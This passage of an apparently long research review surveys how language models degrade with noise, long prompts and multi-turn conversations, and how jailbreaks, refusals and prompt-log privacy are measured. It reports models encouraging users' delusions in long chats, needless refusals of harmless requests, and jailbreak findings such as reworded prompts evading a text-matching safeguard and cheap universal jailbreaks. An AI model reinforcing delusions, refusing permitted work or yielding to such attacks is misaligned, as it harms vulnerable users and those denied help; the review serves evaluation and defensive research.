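| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 47.2% |

The two strongest models, both from 2025, were almost unaffected. GPT-4o mini lost 21 points when irrelevant sentences were added, and fell below 80% of its original accuracy at the mildest level. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, was unaffected by the extra sentences but lost 25 points when typos were added, so a model's resistance to one kind of noise poorly predicts its resistance to another.

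This steadiness may not extend to less familiar problems. The 100 originals come from a test set that has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two irrelevant details lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 20% on maths problems written in Bangla for grades 6 to 8. In *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), the accuracy of a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, fell from 82.8% to 80.3% on olympiad problems, but the irrelevant text was an extract from Shakespeare that also made the prompt much longer.

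Golsefid also rewrote problems so that they had no answer, a change that a model should not ignore. All four models detected at least 92% of the problems that lacked essential information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini detected only 7–8% of the problems with an impossible premise, and for the rest they usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

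## Long prompts and long conversations

An irrelevant sentence in a maths problem may distract a model, but it also makes the prompt longer. The effects of distraction and length are hard to tell apart in long prompts, because the number of tokens, the amount of distracting text and the number of turns tend to grow together. A two-hour chat with an assistant adds to all three, while a long jailbreak around a short request adds tokens and distracting text.

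Experiments that test long prompts and long conversations separately suggest that a modest amount of filler does little harm to most recent models on easy tasks, but that long filler does some harm on hard ones. Spreading one instruction over several messages harmed the performance of 2025 models far more. The effect of long conversations on safety depends on the model, since the same conversation made some assistants riskier and others more careful.

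### Adding nothing but filler

In a padding experiment, the researcher keeps the question and the facts needed to answer it the same and adds only filler. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) ran an early, carefully controlled version in *Same Task, More Tokens*. Previous studies of long inputs had changed the task along with the length, so a lower score could have meant that the longer task was harder.

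Each question depended on two facts. In one, a paragraph places Ethan Washington in John's living room, another mentions that the room has a marble floor, and the model has to say whether he is in a marble-floored room. The researchers wrote 100 such problems for each of three tasks and extended each problem from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%, although 3,000 tokens is far fewer than the models could accept.

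Levy and colleagues varied the filler to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. In one version, the filler was copies of the two key paragraphs, so the prompt contained nothing irrelevant and the model did not have to search for the relevant text. Accuracy still fell, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Extracts from books mostly reduced accuracy more than paragraphs from similar problems did, although the researchers had expected unrelated text to be easier to ignore. Some of the loss occurred because, with longer inputs, models more often gave no answer, which counted as wrong, and leaned towards answering "false".

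### Finding the right text and still failing

Such failures can happen even when the model can find the relevant passage, though a common explanation is that it can't. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by asking models to recite the passage. They put the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. At that length, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%.

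To remove the distraction, they then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model's calculations skipped it entirely. The model worked from exactly the same words as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. On a task of adding up three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47%, and that of Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell from 66% to 32%.

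Distance isn't the whole explanation either. When Du and colleagues moved the facts next to the question and put all the blank space before them, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still got every addition right and lost 1 point on the multiple-choice test, 3 on programming and 7 on school maths. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. The figures for Claude look unreliable, because the losses listed for two different tasks are identical and Claude's multiple-choice accuracy falls to about 15%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

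The researchers also tried having the model first recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the model finding the facts, which is harder in real documents than in these tests.

### Newer models

*VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated 3D environments, added 750 words to the input of ten models on one of its tasks. Adding ordinary prose changed each model's total by at most one success in 19 or 20 attempts. Adding repetitive filler cut Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20 successes to 7, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded every time with either type of text. Both additions had the same number of words, so Sonnet's drop was due to the repetition rather than the length. But 750 words is not much, and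 seven of the ten models had perfect scores before any text was added, so the test would miss a small effect.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) used eight kinds of padding and also found that not all models had trouble with length. Some did much worse with English filler in particular.

The losses are clearer on harder problems. In their Shakespeare test, Rodionov and colleagues gave 400 olympiad maths problems to five models from 2025 and 2026. Each model attempted the problems with nothing before them, after a long extract from the plays, and as the second turn of a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. The last two columns show the change in the number of reasoning tokens, the tokens a model writes while working towards its answer.

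| Model | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | As second turn | Reasoning after Shakespeare | Reasoning as second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | −14% | −6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | −21% | +3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | −43% | −40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | −51% | −18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | −32% | −19% |

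With 400 problems, each of these drops could be off by about 6 points if we treat the runs as independent, but all ten are in the same direction. The larger losses of 9 to 15 points in the paper's text match a different condition, in which the model had to solve two problems in one prompt.

The models seem to lose accuracy because they check their work less. In one model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was only 12% shorter with the filler, but the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. To test whether the filler caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly complete reasoning and had the model rewrite them. The model ended its reasoning in that stretch 21% of the time with no filler in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. With the filler, it also wrote "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning up to the cut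 was identical, so the filler must account for the difference.

Less checking doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens in a second turn, and its accuracy only dropped from 89.6% to 88.7%. In a separate test with 50 runs per problem, accuracy dropped mostly on medium and hard problems.

### One instruction spread over several turns

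In those tests, the earlier turn had nothing to do with the question. Real users often reveal what they want bit by bit, and Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this worsens models' performance. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, such as programming, database queries and school maths, and split each into small pieces.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds about one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

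GPT-4o mini simulated the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation. Each of the 15 models received every instruction ten times in each of three forms: whole, split over several turns, and split into bullet points in a single message. The bulleted form is the control because it keeps the changed wording but removes the turns.

Models scored 95% as well when the instruction was reworded as bullet points as when it was given whole, so the rewording did little harm. When the instruction was spread over several turns, their scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1 got 91.7% of the maths problems right with the whole instruction, 89.7% with bullet points and 70.7% over several turns. On database queries its scores, in the same order, were 93.0%, 86.5% and 46.0%. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores.

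Laban and Hayashi divide this loss into two parts, using the ten scores for each instruction:

- Aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run
- Unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile, roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one

Aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the paper concludes that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

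The overall loss is well supported, but its division between aptitude and unreliability depends heavily on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in 8 of 10 runs then scores 100 on both aptitude and unreliability, and so does a model that solves it in only 2. If a model fell from ten successes to five, the whole loss would count as unreliability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same measures to question answering, where answers can earn partial credit. When models answered from memory, spreading the question over several turns lowered aptitude and left unreliability unchanged. When they could look up documents, the loss was mainly in the worst runs.

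Laban and Hayashi tested how the number of turns affects GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. The researchers attribute the failures partly to models guessing missing details, proposing a full solution too early and then relying on it.

A recap at the end of a conversation recovers only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when the user gave all the facts in one message, 59.1% when the facts were spread over several turns, and 76.6% when the user also restated everything at the end. The recap contained all the information, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come largely from the earlier turns. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore get better results by starting a new one with the complete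 request.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the prompt contained the whole instruction, but left it at around 30 points in conversations. This is probably because each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a tiny early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

Models from late 2025 and 2026 still have trouble when requests develop over time, though the newer tests change more than the number of turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 with users who revised their requests or switched to a different one. Accuracy was up to about 30% lower than when the models received a single complete request. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models each worked through 542 programming tasks over eight turns, and on 40–73% of the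 tasks they broke something that had worked earlier. Each turn added a requirement, so the programs also became harder to write. The result reflects what a programmer might experience, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length.

### Safeguards in deployed assistants

Very long conversations are a fairly new problem. The original ChatGPT could take in only 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, before it lost the earliest messages, while some current models accept more than a million tokens.

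OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement included no figures on how often this happened.

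Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had picked scenarios in which the model was likely to fail, so the figure doesn't measure reliability in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

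Earlier messages can also make an answer safer, and the update relies on this. A request that looks ordinary on its own may be alarming after an hour of distressed messages, so OpenAI trained the model to take the earlier messages into account.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that conversation history made replies riskier in some cases and safer in others. They wrote the user's side of a 116-turn conversation in which a fictional user comes to believe that reality is a simulation and an earlier ChatGPT model encourages the belief. They then sent the same 12 worrying messages to five models with no history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens). Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside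 help.

As the history grew, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant showed more safe behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model when there was no history, so a short test would have revealed its problem.

The experiment can't show whether length was responsible. The story becomes more extreme as it goes on, so the 116-turn version differs from the 50-turn version in content as well as length, and there was no harmless conversation of equal length for comparison. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for each combination, although a few repeats gave similar results. The raters didn't know which model had written each reply, but they knew how much conversation history preceded it.

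*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, varying how many earlier messages a model could see. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often and tried to discourage violence less often when it could see more of the conversation. Moore and colleagues say the chatbot's earlier replies in the transcript don't fully explain this.

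Only long conversations can supply a long history, so results at great depth may come from different users than results at shallow depth. *DelusionEval* therefore includes a version of its analysis that uses the same stretches of conversation at every depth, up to 400 messages. The finding still covers only one model and a small group of people who had come to harm, so it is weak evidence about typical users.

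API results may also differ from what people see in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 20-turn conversations through both and got different results. When it tested the same API model again two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed.

Outside evaluators can also simulate users, as the research group Transluce did in a study reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to make its simulated users more lifelike.

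### Why logs can't settle the question

If an operator finds that long conversations fail three times as often as short ones, length may not be the cause. A hard problem takes more messages, and the model is more likely to fail at it. A wrong answer makes the user try again, so failure can also lengthen a conversation. And someone in distress may talk for hours and say things that models handle badly.

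An invented example shows how much length can appear to matter when it has no effect. Of 1,000 conversations, 100 are about hard problems and 900 about easy ones. The model fails on 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, whatever their length. If 60% of the hard conversations and 10% of the easy ones run long, the model fails in 19% of the 150 long conversations and about 7% of the 850 short ones. The long conversations have almost three times the failure rate because more of them are about hard problems.

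Content does affect length in real logs. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A model that responds badly to romantic messages would therefore appear to get worse as conversations get longer.

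The same confusion arises with the length of a model's own reasoning. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy in one Qwen model (−0.25) because the model wrote more on attempts that were going badly. Among attempts that followed the same plan, models trained to reason were about equally accurate however much they wrote.

To isolate the effect of length, the investigator has to set it rather than observe it. The design below keeps the final message the same and changes only what comes before it. Every row except the top one has about the same number of tokens.

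| Before the final message | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| Neutral filler in one message | The number of tokens |
| Distracting text in one message | Distraction |
| The same distracting text, split into turns | The number of turns |
| A real conversation with as many turns | The content of the conversation |

The final messages should come from real long conversations, so that the test includes the hard problems and distressed users that short tests leave out. They also have to make sense on their own, since a model with no history can't answer "try the other one". The results in *VeriWorld* depended heavily on the filler, so it's worth using more than one kind. Each version needs its own repeat-run baseline.

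## Jailbreak attempts found in the wild and how well refusals hold

Jailbreaks are often long. In the first large collection of jailbreaks shared online, from 2023, they averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as the ordinary prompts in the same collection. Such a collection gives a good idea of what attackers write, but it can't show how often people send jailbreaks or how often the jailbreaks work. Measuring how firmly a model refuses takes more than one try per prompt. By 2026 the best-defended models had become much harder to break, but researchers could still break a competing model for $58.

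### A year of jailbreaks from public communities

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. For most sources, they relied on users to identify jailbreaks, counting a prompt as one if its author had tagged it as a jailbreak or posted it somewhere devoted to them. This gave 1,405 jailbreak prompts in all. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, though the paper doesn't report how often their labels matched the users' tags.

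Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate of how often people try them. The figure depends on which sources the researchers chose. The share was 0.6% on one prompt-sharing website, 4.6% on another, and 100% in a Reddit community for jailbreaks, where the researchers counted every prompt as a jailbreak. The figure also counts posts rather than uses, so a jailbreak copied by thousands of people counts the same as one nobody tries.

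Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days and produced about nine each, or roughly 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on the prompt-sharing websites rather than on Reddit or Discord.

Shen and colleagues also found that many jailbreaks are similar in meaning to harmless prompts that ask a model to play a character, which makes them hard to detect automatically. One of the Reddit communities tagged both "Bypass & Personas". Length doesn't separate them well either, because jailbreaks are only 1.5 times as long on average, so many ordinary prompts are longer than many jailbreaks.

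The researchers then used collected jailbreaks to ask six models forbidden questions from 13 categories. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. This appears to be the same version that refused harmless labelling questions when Salinas and Morstatter put them inside two popular jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have relied heavily on recognising particular texts. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Testing a model only with word-for-word copies of published jailbreaks can make it look safer than it is.

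### Attempts, refusals and successes

The attempt rate is the number of jailbreak attempts divided by all prompts. It measures what users do, so it can jump after a news story even if the model stays the same. Refusal rate and attack success rate measure how the model, or the whole service around it, responds.

| Measure | Question it answers | Choices that change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | How often do people try? | How to recognise an attempt; whether to divide by prompts, conversations or users |
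| Refusal rate | How often does the model decline? | Which prompts to include; what counts as declining |
| Attack success rate | How often does trying work? | Whether to divide by tries, requests or jailbreaks; how harmful an answer has to be |

An operator needs both the attempt rate and the attack success rate to know how many attacks succeed. If the success rate halves while attempts triple, the number of successful attacks rises by half.

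The measured success rate of jailbreaks can depend as much on how the grader defines success as on the model. Suppose a model receives 200 jailbreak attempts. It openly refuses 120 (60%), answers 50 with harmless generalities and gives forbidden material in 30. The attack success rate is 15% if only forbidden material counts as a success, and 40% if everything except a refusal does. Even the lower figure may overstate the danger, because a forbidden answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

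The choice of requests also affects the average success rate. Political lobbying and legal opinions had the highest success rates in the 2023 tests, at 86% and 79%. OpenAI's rules at the time restricted both, but few people would consider a legal opinion as serious as malware, and an average over all 13 categories gives them the same weight. A low average over jailbreaks can understate the risk if a few of them succeed almost every time, because attackers can pick the one that works best.

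A high success rate also doesn't show that the jailbreak had any effect. Dolly, an open model, gave forbidden answers about 86% of the time without a jailbreak. Researchers can control for this by sending the same requests without the jailbreak, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested a public jailbreak on two versions of ChatGPT.

A model's refusals are only part of a service's defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. The 41% that Sol didn't refuse would not necessarily have succeeded as attacks, because OpenAI also runs classifiers that can catch what the model lets through. Most of OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 went into those classifiers.

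### When one phrasing gets an answer and another a refusal

Rewording a prompt can change refusals as well as answers. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using 2,000 harmless prompts from existing tests that sound risky. They had each prompt reworded five times and kept only versions that passed automatic checks for similar meaning, different wording and acceptable risk, which left just over 10,000 prompts.

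An ordinary refusal rate can't show whether a model treats a request consistently across phrasings. Suppose every request comes in six phrasings and the model refuses 4.65% of all prompts. It might refuse 4.65% of the requests in every phrasing, or 27.9% of them in just one phrasing each. In the second case, the model sometimes refuses six times as many requests, and users could get an answer to most of them by rewording.

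Anonto and colleagues tried to capture the difference with three metrics. For each refused prompt, they found the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning and scored each pair on three things:

- Drift = how far apart the tokens of the two prompts are in the model's internal representation
- Probability shift = how much the model's probabilities for the tokens differ
- Perplexity contrast = how much more surprising the model finds one prompt than the other, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

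The score for a pair is 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast. A prompt's confusion index is the average score over its five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
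| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent than Qwen's.

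That factor depends mostly on the choice of cut-off. The two average indexes are only 0.067 apart, but with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034, the 0.75 cut-off is close to Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.70 would give confusion rates of about 83% and 19%, a factor of four.

It's also doubtful that the index measures inconsistency. Refusing one prompt and accepting another is most clearly inconsistent when the two are nearly the same, but the index goes up as they become less alike. Llama 2 13B refused most of the prompts, so there were fewer accepted prompts to compare each refused one with, and the closest were probably less similar, which alone could raise the model's score.

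The paper breaks down Mistral's results by type of rewording and reports that refusals of risky-sounding versions were less confused than refusals of safe ones. The confusion rate was 27.8% for one risky group, which works out to 5 of 18 refusals, and 59.4% for one safe group, or 19 of 32. Another safe group had a rate of 27.3%, or 3 of 11, about the same as the risky group. The versions in both low-rate groups shared few letters with the original, so the amount of rewording may explain the difference better than the risk.

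The labels are also crude, because any response containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't" counted as a refusal. If someone asked whether two cleaning products are safe together, the helpful answer "You can't mix them, because they give off a toxic gas" would count as a refusal. Anonto and colleagues also sent each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so some of the contradictions may be chance variation between runs.

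The question is still worth asking, but simpler counts would be a better way to answer it. An investigator could report the share of requests that a model refuses in some phrasings and answers in others, then compare it with the share that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers when the same phrasing is repeated.

### Sending the same harmful prompt again

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful prompts. Model A has a 90% chance of refusing each prompt. Model B always refuses 90 of them and never refuses the other ten. If each prompt is tried only once, both models refuse about 90% of the prompts, so nobody could tell them apart.

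After ten tries per prompt, Model A will have answered about 65 of the 100 prompts at least once, since the chance of it refusing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Model B will have answered the same ten prompts every time. Model B's developer therefore has ten specific requests to fix, while Model A has no obvious gap, but anyone who keeps trying will eventually get it to answer nearly anything.

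GPT-4o mini looked more like Model B in repeated runs by Kher and colleagues. They estimated a 90% probability that, for at least one of their 100 harmful prompts, the model refuses less than 2% of the time. A single run had also overstated how many prompts it refuses reliably. But that run always used the most probable token, while the repeated runs used temperature 1, so the different settings may explain some of the gap.

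Repeating every prompt equally often wastes tries on those whose behaviour is already clear. Kher and colleagues therefore choose the next prompt according to what its answer would add:

1. Set a threshold, such as a refusal rate of 80%.
2. For each prompt, use the answers so far to calculate g, the probability that its true refusal rate is below the threshold. The uncertainty is g(1 − g), which is highest when g is 0.5.
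3. Calculate how much one more answer would reduce this uncertainty on average.
4. Send the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its g and repeat.

For example, a model has received three prompts five times each, and has refused the first five times, the second three times and the third never. If all refusal rates were equally likely at the start, g is 0.26 for the first prompt, 0.90 for the second and above 0.999 for the third. The expected reductions are about 0.017, 0.003 and almost zero. The next try goes to the first prompt, because five refusals aren't enough to show that its refusal rate is above 80%.

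With a refusal-rate threshold of 80% or lower, the method needed 54–84% fewer tries on the harmful prompts than going through them in order, but at 95% it had no clear advantage. It takes 13 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 80%, but 58 to be equally sure that it is above 95%. When the model refuses nearly everything, almost every prompt needs those 58 tries, so choosing which prompt to try next saves little.

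The method can also compare two models by sending both the same prompt each time. In a simulation where each model got half as many tries as there were prompts, it identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for going through the prompts in order.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, released a free tool called optstop that works on a similar principle. It keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

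Repeating a jailbreak attempt doesn't correct for an unreliable grader. If the grader's verdicts vary, the estimated refusal rate depends on both the model and the grader, and more attempts only make that combined figure more precise.

### The time and money it takes to break a model

Known jailbreaks mostly fail against the best-defended models, so a success rate on a fixed set of them is not very informative. The AI Security Institute instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

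The experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The second model took more effort to break than the first, but once broken it still answered 89% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the first.

A 40-fold rise is a striking figure, but it rests on one pair of models and one kind of request, the misuse of biology, which companies defend most heavily. There is also only one time for each model, and another expert might have been quicker or slower. Other comparisons in the same report show how much the choice of test matters:

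| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| A model with public weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

On the same model, switching to a different kind of harmful request cut the time from five hours to ten minutes, which cancels most of the improvement shown in the top row. A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, attributes the gains to investment in engineering rather than to greater intelligence.

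The AI Security Institute had not listed a second trends report by late October 2026, but it had published tests of individual models. In spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. The earlier report's figure was seven hours, but it was for biology requests rather than hacking, so the two figures don't show whether safeguards got better or worse.

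Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of searching for universal jailbreaks in that model.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four models on chemical, biological and cyber attacks under identical conditions. Developing a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000, over 200 times the cost for Grok.

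FAR.AI's failure to break two services is the best evidence that the top safeguards have improved since 2025. It doesn't refute the Institute's finding that every tested system can be broken, because FAR.AI's search was limited in scope and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. The result also helps explain the low refusal rate for Sol, one of those two services. OpenAI found that the model alone refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks, but FAR.AI tested the service as a whole.

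"Every tested system" also leaves out systems the Institute didn't get to test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released that model in September without the Institute's testing, for the first time. If more developers do this, the Institute's record will cover fewer of the models people use.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes prompt logs that attackers accidentally exposed online. The logs show that in 2026 people of all skill levels often got past refusals with little effort.

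### Missed attacks and refusals of harmless users

An operator could stop every jailbreak by refusing everything, so an attack success rate means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, even a small rate of needless refusals can affect many more people than the attacks do.

In an invented example, a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. If its safeguards stop 95% of the attempts and refuse 1% of harmless prompts, 50 attempts succeed and 9,990 harmless prompts go unanswered. Only about 9% of the refusals are of jailbreak attempts. Stricter safeguards that stop 99% of attempts but refuse 3% of harmless prompts would let 10 attempts succeed and leave 29,970 harmless prompts unanswered.

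The stricter setting prevents 40 attacks but adds 19,980 needless refusals, or about 500 for each attack prevented. That is worthwhile if the attacks could help someone make a weapon, but not if they only produce rude jokes. This is another reason to report success rates separately for each kind of request.

The Institute points out that misuse is easier to block without hindering useful work when the requests involved have few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity is harder because a network's defenders and attackers may ask the same question. OpenAI deals with this partly by making GPT-6 Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. That spares most users the stricter setting, but misclassifying an account can affect all of that person's requests rather than just one.

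Anonto and colleagues chose prompts that sound risky, so the refusal rates they measured, such as 8% for o3, can't be used to estimate how often a real service refuses needlessly. To measure that, an operator would need a random sample of real traffic and a grader that can tell a needless refusal from a justified one.

A model can handle unsafe requests more safely and refuse fewer harmless ones at the same time if it gets better at telling the two apart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports both improvements in GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give the rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the new model still refuses harmless requests.

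## Personal data inside prompts and prompt logs

To measure refusals, operators need random samples of real traffic, which contain a lot of personal data. In one large set of ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers, about a third of messages revealed something personal. These details can change the model's answer because they are part of the prompt, and they also make logs risky to keep. In 2026 the security company Dragos planted fake credentials in nearly two million prompts and found that attackers were copying prompts from three companies that run models.

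### How often people disclose personal data

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, with only one per IP address so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. The researchers used a commercial Microsoft tool to tag personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, organisations, email addresses and web addresses. Because a message can be sensitive without containing PII, they also had GPT-4 label topics including health, finances, sex, relationships, mental health, job applications and politics.

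The tool found PII in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories, such as drug use. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's positive labels for each topic and dropped one topic where too many were wrong. The remaining labels were right 87% of the time on average, but the check didn't measure how many sensitive messages GPT-4 missed.

The 70% figure is a poor estimate of how often people reveal something about themselves. Most of the tags were names of people and organisations, and WildChat contains a lot of fiction, so the tool flagged invented characters along with real people. It also mistook code such as "object.id" for web addresses. The paper describes finding PII in 48% of translation requests as unexpected, though that is well below its overall rate. However, WildChat's curators had already removed some PII, so the original conversations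 contained more.

WildChat's users also knew that others would read their conversations, and some may have chosen the service to hide their activity from OpenAI. Newer studies instead ask people to donate their existing chat histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses 1.24 million messages collected from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information, in 20 categories. Work and education made up 25% of the flagged messages, lifestyle 19%, mood and personality 12%, and location 11%. Account credentials made up 1.9%, or about 8,000 messages.

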